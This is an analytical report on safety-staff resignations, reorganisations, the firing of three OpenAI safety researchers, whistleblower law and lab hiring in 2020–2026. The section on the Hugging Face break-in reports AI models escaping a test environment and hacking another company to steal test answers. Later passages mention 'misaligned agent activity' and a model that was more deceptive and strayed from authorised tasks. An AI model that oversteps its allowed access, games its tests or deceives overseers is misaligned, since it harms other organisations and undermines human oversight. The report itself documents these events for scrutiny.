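The exits had a clearer influence on the federal bill. Grassley received the whistleblowers' letter, wrote to OpenAI about its agreements and introduced the bill nine months later. Sayidali and colleagues open their case for federal protection with Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. The exits gave Grassley a new example, but by his own account he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, so he might well have proposed something similar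 after a scandal at another AI company.

The bill most clearly connected to the exits is the one that has not become law. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats were still asking Altman by letter in October 2026 to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

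## January to September 2026: resignations and reorganisations at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

California's SB 53 protects some employees who take their concerns to the authorities. The two researchers who made the news in February 2026 instead resigned, one from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic, and then addressed the public.

### Two resignations and a closed team in February

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on Monday 9 February. She had spent two years there guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", she objected to the ads OpenAI had recently introduced in ChatGPT. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in money, but she thought OpenAI might have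 lost interest in some of the larger problems AI creates for society.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He said people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he doesn't seem to have accused the company of anything specific. He planned to move back to Britain, work on poetry and "become invisible", according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*.

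Reporters, including Barrett (2026) in *AI safety shake-up*, treated the two resignations as one story. Neither company seems to have changed a policy in response, and there is no sign of a staff petition or a refused grant over either one. Sharma's letter gave supporters nothing to demand. Hitzig's complaint was more specific and concerned OpenAI's own users. The studies of corporate misconduct suggest that this kind of complaint harms a company most, but nobody has isolated a loss to OpenAI caused by her essay.

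OpenAI had also just closed its mission alignment team, which it set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved all seven employees to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Most staff also kept their jobs in the closures at Meta and Microsoft in 2022 and 2023.

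### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024, left. He had joined in 2021, and his work included testing models for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

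The argument for the merger, as for Meta's reorganisation in 2023, is that safety staff work beside the people who build the models. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both safety and research. If a safety test would delay a research project, Glaese has to weigh the delay against the risk, and nobody at her level has safety as their only job. Heidecke doesn't seem to have objected to this in public, and his exit drew much less attention than Jan Leike's in 2024.

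### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, eleven days after the news of Heidecke's exit, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. By 5 August, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also got into other companies' systems. These disclosures gave readers a recent example to think of whenever OpenAI reorganised a safety team or a researcher resigned with a warning, whereas earlier resignations over the loss of control had mostly come with warnings about the future.

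### Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, about a week after disclosing the break-in. Engadget and other outlets repeated the story on 17 August (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI was preparing to go public, and the reports described the change as streamlining.

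The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* and admits that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

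Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, but disagree about whether those staff are still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI's statement establishes that the senior staff share a boss, but not that they work as a unit, so the two accounts are closer than the denial suggests. It is unclear who belongs to the team, and whether anyone below Jain still combines the separate findings into one judgement about a model.

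The combined judgement matters because a danger can fall under several subjects. At Hugging Face, the models were skilled at hacking and also did something nobody had asked them to do. A cybersecurity group might measure the hacking skill and leave the unrequested behaviour to another team. Constantin made a similar point in the original article, that no single team now had the whole picture.

OpenAI denied the headline about closing this team within a day. Meta, by contrast, did not answer a trade publication's questions when it split up its Responsible AI team in 2023. OpenAI's quick response, soon after the break-in and before a share sale, suggests that it expected some fallout from the story. It doesn't show whether that expectation affected how OpenAI organised the work.

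### Google moves its responsibility team out of DeepMind

Google also moved its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which deals with governments and public policy. According to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a report by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, the move led to fears that the team would lose access and independence and become worse at detecting threats.

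The worry about access is understandable because someone who works in the laboratory can hear about a new model early and ask its developers to change it, while someone in another department may have to wait for an invitation. The effect on independence is less clear. DeepMind's managers want to release models, so a team outside DeepMind might be freer to criticise them. But global affairs has to defend Google to lawmakers, so awkward findings are unwelcome there too.

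Google could reasonably argue that the staff who assess its AI should work closely with those who handle regulation, especially now that several American states regulate the largest models. Some safety work also seems to have stayed in the laboratory, since Google still had a vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. But Google had moved its responsible AI teams into DeepMind only in April 2024, and a team that changes departments every two years or so has to keep rebuilding the contacts through which it influences products. As with Google's earlier reorganisations, no large staff protest seems to have followed.

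### The petition to slow AI down

Staff at rival companies had begun to organise together by then. In February more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

A much larger petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools might include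 ways to check that every company is slowing down.

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list of signers made on the first day, when it had 1,134 names. Of these signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reprints estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed. These estimates are rough because they use headcounts from LinkedIn.

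| | Letter for Timnit Gebru, from December 2020 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers at AI companies | 2,695, all at Google | 1,324, at more than ten companies |
| Share of staff | 2.0% of Alphabet | Anthropic 9.8%, OpenAI 3.3%, Google DeepMind 1.9% |
| Other signers | 4,302 | Open only to AI company staff |
| Addressed to | Google's managers | The US government |
| Main demands | An explanation of Gebru's removal and a commitment to academic freedom | Tools for slowing AI development later |
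| Senior managers | Had to answer the letter | Signed it themselves |
| Companies' response | Apologies and a private review, but no reinstatement | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The 2026 petition had far more senior signers than the letter for Gebru, though about fourteen times as many people had signed that letter at Google alone. The petition's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Chen and Jain also signed, less than three weeks after the merger that changed their own safety organisation.

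Executives could sign because the petition required nothing of their companies. It did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention staff who had left or the treatment of those who object. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. A slowdown that binds every competitor also harms each company much less than slowing down alone.

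Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google replied more generally that it was committed to developing AI safely and for the benefit of society, according to 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the petition was "softpedaling" a danger of human extinction.

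Dozens of current OpenAI employees signed the petition by name, whereas all four who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 stayed anonymous. This doesn't prove that AI companies had become tolerant of critics, because the 2024 signers were asking their employer to give up power over them, while the petition's signers were agreeing with their employer's stated policy. Even so, 267 of the petition's first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, including some at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, perhaps because they feared strangers online more than their managers.

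### What Sanders did with it

On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and told them to pause AI development. Sanders (2026) began with the news stories about companies losing control of their technology. He cited the petition, which had more than 1,100 signatures, although its signers had not asked for an immediate pause.

Sanders also cited the companies' own pledges, which the Chinese journalist 鲍 lists in *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to delay or pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop developing a model if they could not adequately reduce a critical risk. Sanders argued that the companies had reached the point where these pledges applied. Anthropic said better monitoring of its tests and more alignment research, which aims to make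 models behave as intended, could overcome such risks.

House Democrats sent letters of their own the same day, and The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reported that none of this activity had yet led to a hearing or subpoena. On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). The petition gave Sanders a useful quotation from inside the industry, but the break-ins probably did more to prompt the letter.

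### Whether people had stopped noticing

By September, safety warnings from departing staff were common enough for newspapers to publish lists of them. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) listed the latest resignation alongside those of nine other scientists. For a while, each new exit seemed to attract less interest than the last. Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

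Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had signed the petition six weeks earlier. In seven posts he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), the first post had 169 million views within five days. That was about 28 times as many as Leike's.

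Coxon was not on a safety team, so his resignation was not a safety-staff exit like the other cases. Criticising work he had done himself may have made him more credible, but support from his colleagues helped more. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Reporters usually have to choose between a former employee's account and the company's, but this time senior staff had largely backed the former employee's.

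Lichtenberg suggests two other reasons. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres since February, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already distrusted them. The second is that people can come to take a claim seriously because they keep seeing it, whether or not the evidence has improved. The break-ins must have mattered too. With so many causes and only three posts to compare, we can't tell from the view counts whether frequent resignations make people less interested, but the counts do make it hard to argue that the public had stopped listening.

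OpenAI's two restructurings in July and Google's move affected far more people than Coxon's resignation but caused no comparable outcry. Fatigue with such news may not be the reason, since the closures of 2022 and 2023 also caused little protest, when such news was much rarer.

A company also loses nothing from views unless someone acts on them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and politicians in Britain asked for a treaty and limits on dangerous models. Lichtenberg counts Sanders's push for legislation as part of the same response, but Sanders had announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned.

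Amodei reacted very differently from Google in 2020. He said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and called for the industry to pace AI development. Lawmakers replied that this was not enough and asked for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Coxon can't take much credit for Amodei's position, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI in June and Amodei had signed the petition in July. Amodei could easily agree with a critic who shared his stated view of the danger. The request to stop racing was harder to accept, and his reply came with a plan to keep building.

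## Autumn 2026: OpenAI fires three safety researchers

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute this and say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the company's chief executive largely agreed with his criticism.

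### The work they did

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR evaluates the risk that people will lose control of AI, and Redwood also does safety research. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation and on the company's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three say she coined "pacing", the word that July's staff petition used for slowing AI development.

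Casar (2026) had already complained about outside access to OpenAI in a letter to Altman on 2 September, which said that "hand-picked investigators" had received only six days of supervised access and could look only at events between 26 June and 13 July. Ten days later, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The company fired its contact for METR, one such evaluator, within about three weeks of that promise.

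### What OpenAI reportedly found

The investigation seems to have started after The Information published an article on 1 September that OpenAI suspected was based on a leak. The article was about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow.

The fullest account of what came next is a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In September, security staff summoned the researchers, who were asked to open their personal phones so that staff could look through their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It found that at least some of them had been messaging Greenblatt with Signal's disappearing-messages setting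 on.

Nobody has published evidence of what those messages contained. Disappearing messages look bad in a leak investigation, but many people use them routinely for privacy, and the setting also deletes anything that might have cleared the three researchers. Reports differ on what kind of information was involved. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the Journal's account mentions model designs, whereas Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

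OpenAI also had reasons to worry about secrecy that were unrelated to its critics. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. After such an arrest, a company would probably be harsher than usual about any employee's private chat with an outsider.

But whatever the reason for their dismissal, the three were internal critics. According to the Journal, they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny.

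### The letter of 8 October

The Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had gone outside company procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". Korbak later wrote that he was called to a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They denied being the source for The Information's article or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models closely, to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, and to let its own researchers talk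 openly with external ones. They also worried that OpenAI might use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

OpenAI evidently saw the letter before the public did. In a memo to staff on 7 October, which OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

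So the two sides claim to agree about what OpenAI should do. They disagree about why it fired the people who were asking for it:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext, and the company was punishing them for putting safety first |
| Did they share secrets with outsiders? | They mishandled information outside company procedures; it has not said publicly what the information was | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
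| Did their contact with METR matter? | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | Korbak says managers told him that how he communicated with METR was the only reason |
| What did Wang do? | It has given no details in public | She says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, which it had let her use for recruiting |
| Who was The Information's source? | It reportedly suspected a leak and investigated | They were not |

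Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI might have found several violations and mentioned only one to Korbak, who says he received nothing in writing. Wang says she asked IT to remove her access to the inbox once she no longer needed it, and that IT never did. This explains why she still had access but doesn't show whether she used it afterwards. The accusation against her, as she describes it, doesn't involve an outside safety group, which makes it harder to attribute all three firings to METR.

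Balesni invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to them in writing, and predicted that it would not. Employers often refuse to discuss individual dismissals, partly because anything they say may come up in a lawsuit, so the lack of detail doesn't prove a pretext. Knowing how OpenAI treats everyone else would tell us more. AI safety is a small field whose members move between companies and nonprofits, and a search of every phone at OpenAI would probably turn up more private chats with outside researchers. If the company tolerated those and punished only three people who had campaigned for openness, the pretext theory would look much stronger. We also lack comparable evidence for Google's firing of Margaret Mitchell and for OpenAI's 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also shared a document with outside researchers.

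### Why the law probably did not protect them

California's whistleblower laws cover reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to private outside groups. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation. Bullock spoke before the researchers had given their side, and declined to judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

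Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. If he is right, he broke no rule. But employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a good reason, or any reason, so he could win a case only if the real reason for his dismissal was one the law forbids.

The three would have a better claim if OpenAI fired them for what they said inside the company. If one of them had warned a manager of a catastrophic risk, SB 53 might apply, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. OpenAI would presumably cite the Signal chats and, in Wang's case, the executive's email as evidence.

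Korbak's public account wouldn't help him much in such a case. He says the company told him it was firing him over his communication with METR, which is probably a legal reason to fire someone. Balesni's claim that the stated reason was a pretext fits the law better, though he would have to identify a particular report that qualified for protection. None of the three is known to have sued.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has the same gap, so the company could fire a critic for talking to an outsider without violating the policy.

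### Whether the law should protect such disclosures

Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect them. Bullock gives no reason in the comment that Nolan quotes, but there are good ones. People who work on the most advanced models know things that competitors and foreign governments would pay for. An official who receives a report usually has duties of confidentiality, but a nonprofit researcher may have none and could join a rival company a month later. If the law let every employee choose an outsider to trust, companies would probably tell their safety staff less and let in fewer evaluators. A seriously worried employee can still go to the attorney general.

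Officials in the attorney general's office may not have the expertise to tell whether a concern about a model is serious. OpenAI itself turned to METR and Redwood when it wanted an independent account of the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators also need to talk to the company's staff, because if they see only the records the company hands over, they may not know what else to ask for. If the company alone decides which conversations are authorised, it can punish staff for the ones that embarrass it while overlooking harmless ones. Many safety concerns also fall below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk and involve no breach of the law, so reporting them to an official might not be protected either.

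A narrower law could protect staff who discuss a safety evaluation with an evaluator that the company has already given access and bound to confidentiality. That would remove most of the objections about trade secrets. If Korbak's account is right, such a law would have covered his work with METR. It probably wouldn't have covered private messages about model designs to an individual at Redwood, if that is what OpenAI found.

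### What OpenAI's staff did

The three researchers warned that their dismissals were discouraging others from speaking. According to Forlini, their letter said current employees were "afraid to speak" and several versions of events were going around the company. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next, and urged employees to take a stand.

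No staff petition or mass resignation is known to have followed, although OpenAI's employees had organised before. Nearly all of them threatened to quit in November 2023, and 330 signed the petition on pacing in its first day. They may have stayed quiet this time out of fear, or because they believed the company's account, which the research leader's memo had given them before the letter became public. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, and the only people to describe a chilling effect publicly were the three fired researchers.

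Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July after a few months as its chief futurist, criticised the company more cautiously. He didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought the kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal. He also thought OpenAI had disclosed too little to justify something as damaging as firing them (凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026)). METR, which needs OpenAI's permission to examine the company's systems, declined to comment to NPR.

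### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the news of the firings, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team and the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

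Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". He mainly blamed the culture, and thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Deccan Chronicle, quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He wanted AI laboratories to run more like nuclear plants, where the first serious error may be too harmful to learn from. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

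The evidence linking this resignation to the firings is weak and rests mainly on timing. Robinson's stated complaint was about years of hurried launches. A magazine essay takes time to write and edit, so he had probably decided to leave before the Journal published its story. The resignation did make it harder for OpenAI to present the firings as a matter of three people and one policy.

Some readers thought it the best essay of its kind because it treated safety as a practical subject with an established literature. Others were suspicious of the author's motives. 凤凰网 reports a suggestion that anyone who publicly leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo gained credibility by risking nearly $2 million in equity to keep the right to speak. OpenAI has since made it safer to speak and easier for former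 staff to sell shares, so its critics have less opportunity to show that they are sincere.

### The letter from Congress

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote on the day of the Journal's story that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted Altman's talk of slowing down for humanity's safety with the firing of people hired to provide it.

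Casar's demand came on 29 October, in a letter to Altman signed by twenty House Democrats. It contained eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked:

- what information the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered that grounds for dismissal;
- whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies;
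- whether Altman would promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information;
- whether OpenAI would keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

The second question is the most useful for judging how OpenAI treats internal critics, because the answer could show that the disputed case is one of several. The letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about the company's safety testing months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Nobody says OpenAI punished those two employees, but if the report is right, they did what the company tells its staff to do and it had little effect.

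OpenAI is not known to have answered by early December. It took three weeks to reply to Casar's first letter about the break-ins, in August. The October letter has more than twice as many signers as the one Google received about Gebru in 2020, but it has no more legal force.

Much of the letter was about cybersecurity, which Casar had been asking OpenAI about since 10 August. The firings gave him new questions, but he and OpenAI would very likely have been exchanging letters that autumn even without them.

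### Two investigations with other causes

OpenAI also came under two official investigations in the week of the firings, though the timing alone doesn't show that the firings caused them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks connected with the company's models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

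Neither the FTC's inquiry nor Bonta's subpoena was about the firings. News of the inquiry came out on 30 September, the day before the Journal's story, and Anthropic hadn't fired any of the three researchers. The subpoena became news on the same day as the firings, so Bonta's office must have been preparing it earlier. Nolan reports that in the same week OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity", meaning its AI agents had done things nobody intended. That announcement would have drawn plenty of attention from regulators even without the firings.

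### Whether the outside evaluations went on

In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and some evaluations continued to appear. On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report on three weeks of tests by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood. They had deep access for much longer than the six days investigators got after the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November.

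This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI didn't cut off all outside evaluators. It doesn't fully answer Balesni's worry about METR, which may have finished its tests before the firings. The British institute is also backed by a government, so OpenAI has more reason to stay on good terms with it than with METR. It is unclear whether OpenAI has yet placed any outside auditors inside the company, as it promised in September.

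Formal access may matter less than informal contact. Even if OpenAI honours every agreement with METR, its employees could become too nervous to answer an evaluator's follow-up question. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the affair as a dispute about how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI could reduce this nervousness with little effort by publishing rules on what its staff may discuss with an approved evaluator.

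### Fears at both companies, and a shelved model

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) carried a video alongside its story about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated a warning about AI in testimony. The video's title doesn't name the witness. Jacob Coxon seems the most likely witness, since he had made the best-known warning by anyone from Anthropic a month earlier. It is unclear how Anthropic responded to the testimony.

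Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

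The report came nearly eight weeks after the firings, so some of OpenAI's staff were still worried, and word of their worries was still getting out. We can't tell from it whether they felt able to say the same things to their managers. Staff at Anthropic, which had not fired the three, had similar fears, so the fears probably had more to do with the models than with how either company treated its critics.

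There is also evidence that OpenAI was listening to its safety staff. On 28 September, three days before the firings became public, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

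Giving up a release hurts a company far more than a critical letter from Congress does, so the decision is hard to dismiss as public relations. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It had spent the summer explaining break-ins by its models, and releasing another model that ignored its instructions would have been dangerous and commercially reckless.

The decision also fits either account of the firings. Jain's staff found the problem in tests the company had asked for, and reported it to people who could stop the launch. OpenAI accused Korbak, Balesni and Wang of mishandling information outside its procedures. A company can take its own test results seriously and still not tolerate employees who discuss its models with outsiders.

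## Hiring, rival companies, investors and customers, 2020 to 2026

Recruits, investors and customers can leave an AI company for a competitor, whereas the twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 could only embarrass it. Offending recruits, investors or customers may therefore do a company the most damage. That damage is hard to study because they don't have to give a reason, and an engineer who ignores a recruiter's email, for example, rarely does.

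### Students who refused to be recruited

After Google fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021, students and "future tech workers" signed a pledge called *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, which used the slogan #RecruitMeNot. They promised not to work for Google, or let it recruit them, until it met the demands in the staff letter supporting Timnit Gebru. About 719 people seem to have signed.

Alphabet's workforce grew by about 21,000 in 2021. If Google would otherwise have hired every signer that year, they would have made up about 3% of the increase, but most would probably never have had an offer. Students had made a similar promise in 2018 over Project Maven, the Pentagon drone contract. Gizmodo's *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google* reported it a week after Google told staff it would not renew the contract, so the pledge probably did little to cause that decision.

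Students have less bargaining power than they once did when they refuse to work for technology companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in its 2026 annual report on hiring that twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, were hiring roughly 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. Belfield had warned of such a loss.

Experienced researchers have more choice, and a survey could in principle show whether they trusted Google less after the firings. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came out five months after Gebru left, but it provides only a baseline because its 524 respondents, who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, answered in the autumn of 2019. They moderately trusted most Western technology companies to shape AI in the public interest, and among the American ones they distrusted Facebook most. They gave their highest scores,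 above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations.

Facebook nevertheless ran one of the industry's largest AI laboratories at the time. Evidently a company can hire enough researchers even when their profession distrusts it, so even a proven fall in trust after departures of ethics or safety staff wouldn't show that the company had trouble hiring.

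### Who moves between the laboratories

Data on where people work are more useful than surveys. SignalFire (2025), the previous year's edition of the hiring report, found that Anthropic kept more of its staff than its main rivals did. Eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. The 2026 edition does not update these figures.

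A newer dataset comes from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results that August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each person who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
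|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | not reported |

The SignalFire column covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) describes them as hired over the last two years, which would be a different group. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its group must have been small. OpenAI's hires reached their two-year mark between 2023 and early 2025, a period that includes most of the safety resignations of 2024. OpenAI's retention rate of 67% is well below Anthropic's 80% but slightly higher than Meta's.

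The eight-to-one ratio alone doesn't show that engineers are especially keen to leave OpenAI, because a difference in company size can produce a similar ratio even when engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. If one laboratory has 4,000 engineers, another has 500, and each loses 1% of them to the other in a year, 40 people move one way and five the other. SignalFire itself says that some of the imbalance is to be expected because Anthropic is "the hot new startup".

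Growth distorts Zeki's ratios in a similar way. A fast-growing company hires many people for each one who leaves, however content its staff are. If all three laboratories lost 10% of their technical staff a year and grew at the rates in the table, Anthropic would hire 16 people for each one who left, OpenAI 11 and DeepMind 4.

Dividing a company's growth rate by one less than its number of hires per leaver gives its yearly departures as a share of staff. The result is about 7% at Anthropic (152 ÷ 21) and 21% at OpenAI (97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough because they assume each company grew in 2025 at its average rate since 2022. Still, the threefold gap is probably too large to come from the method alone, and it agrees with SignalFire's finding that Anthropic keeps people longer.

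### Safety, pay and the freedom to publish

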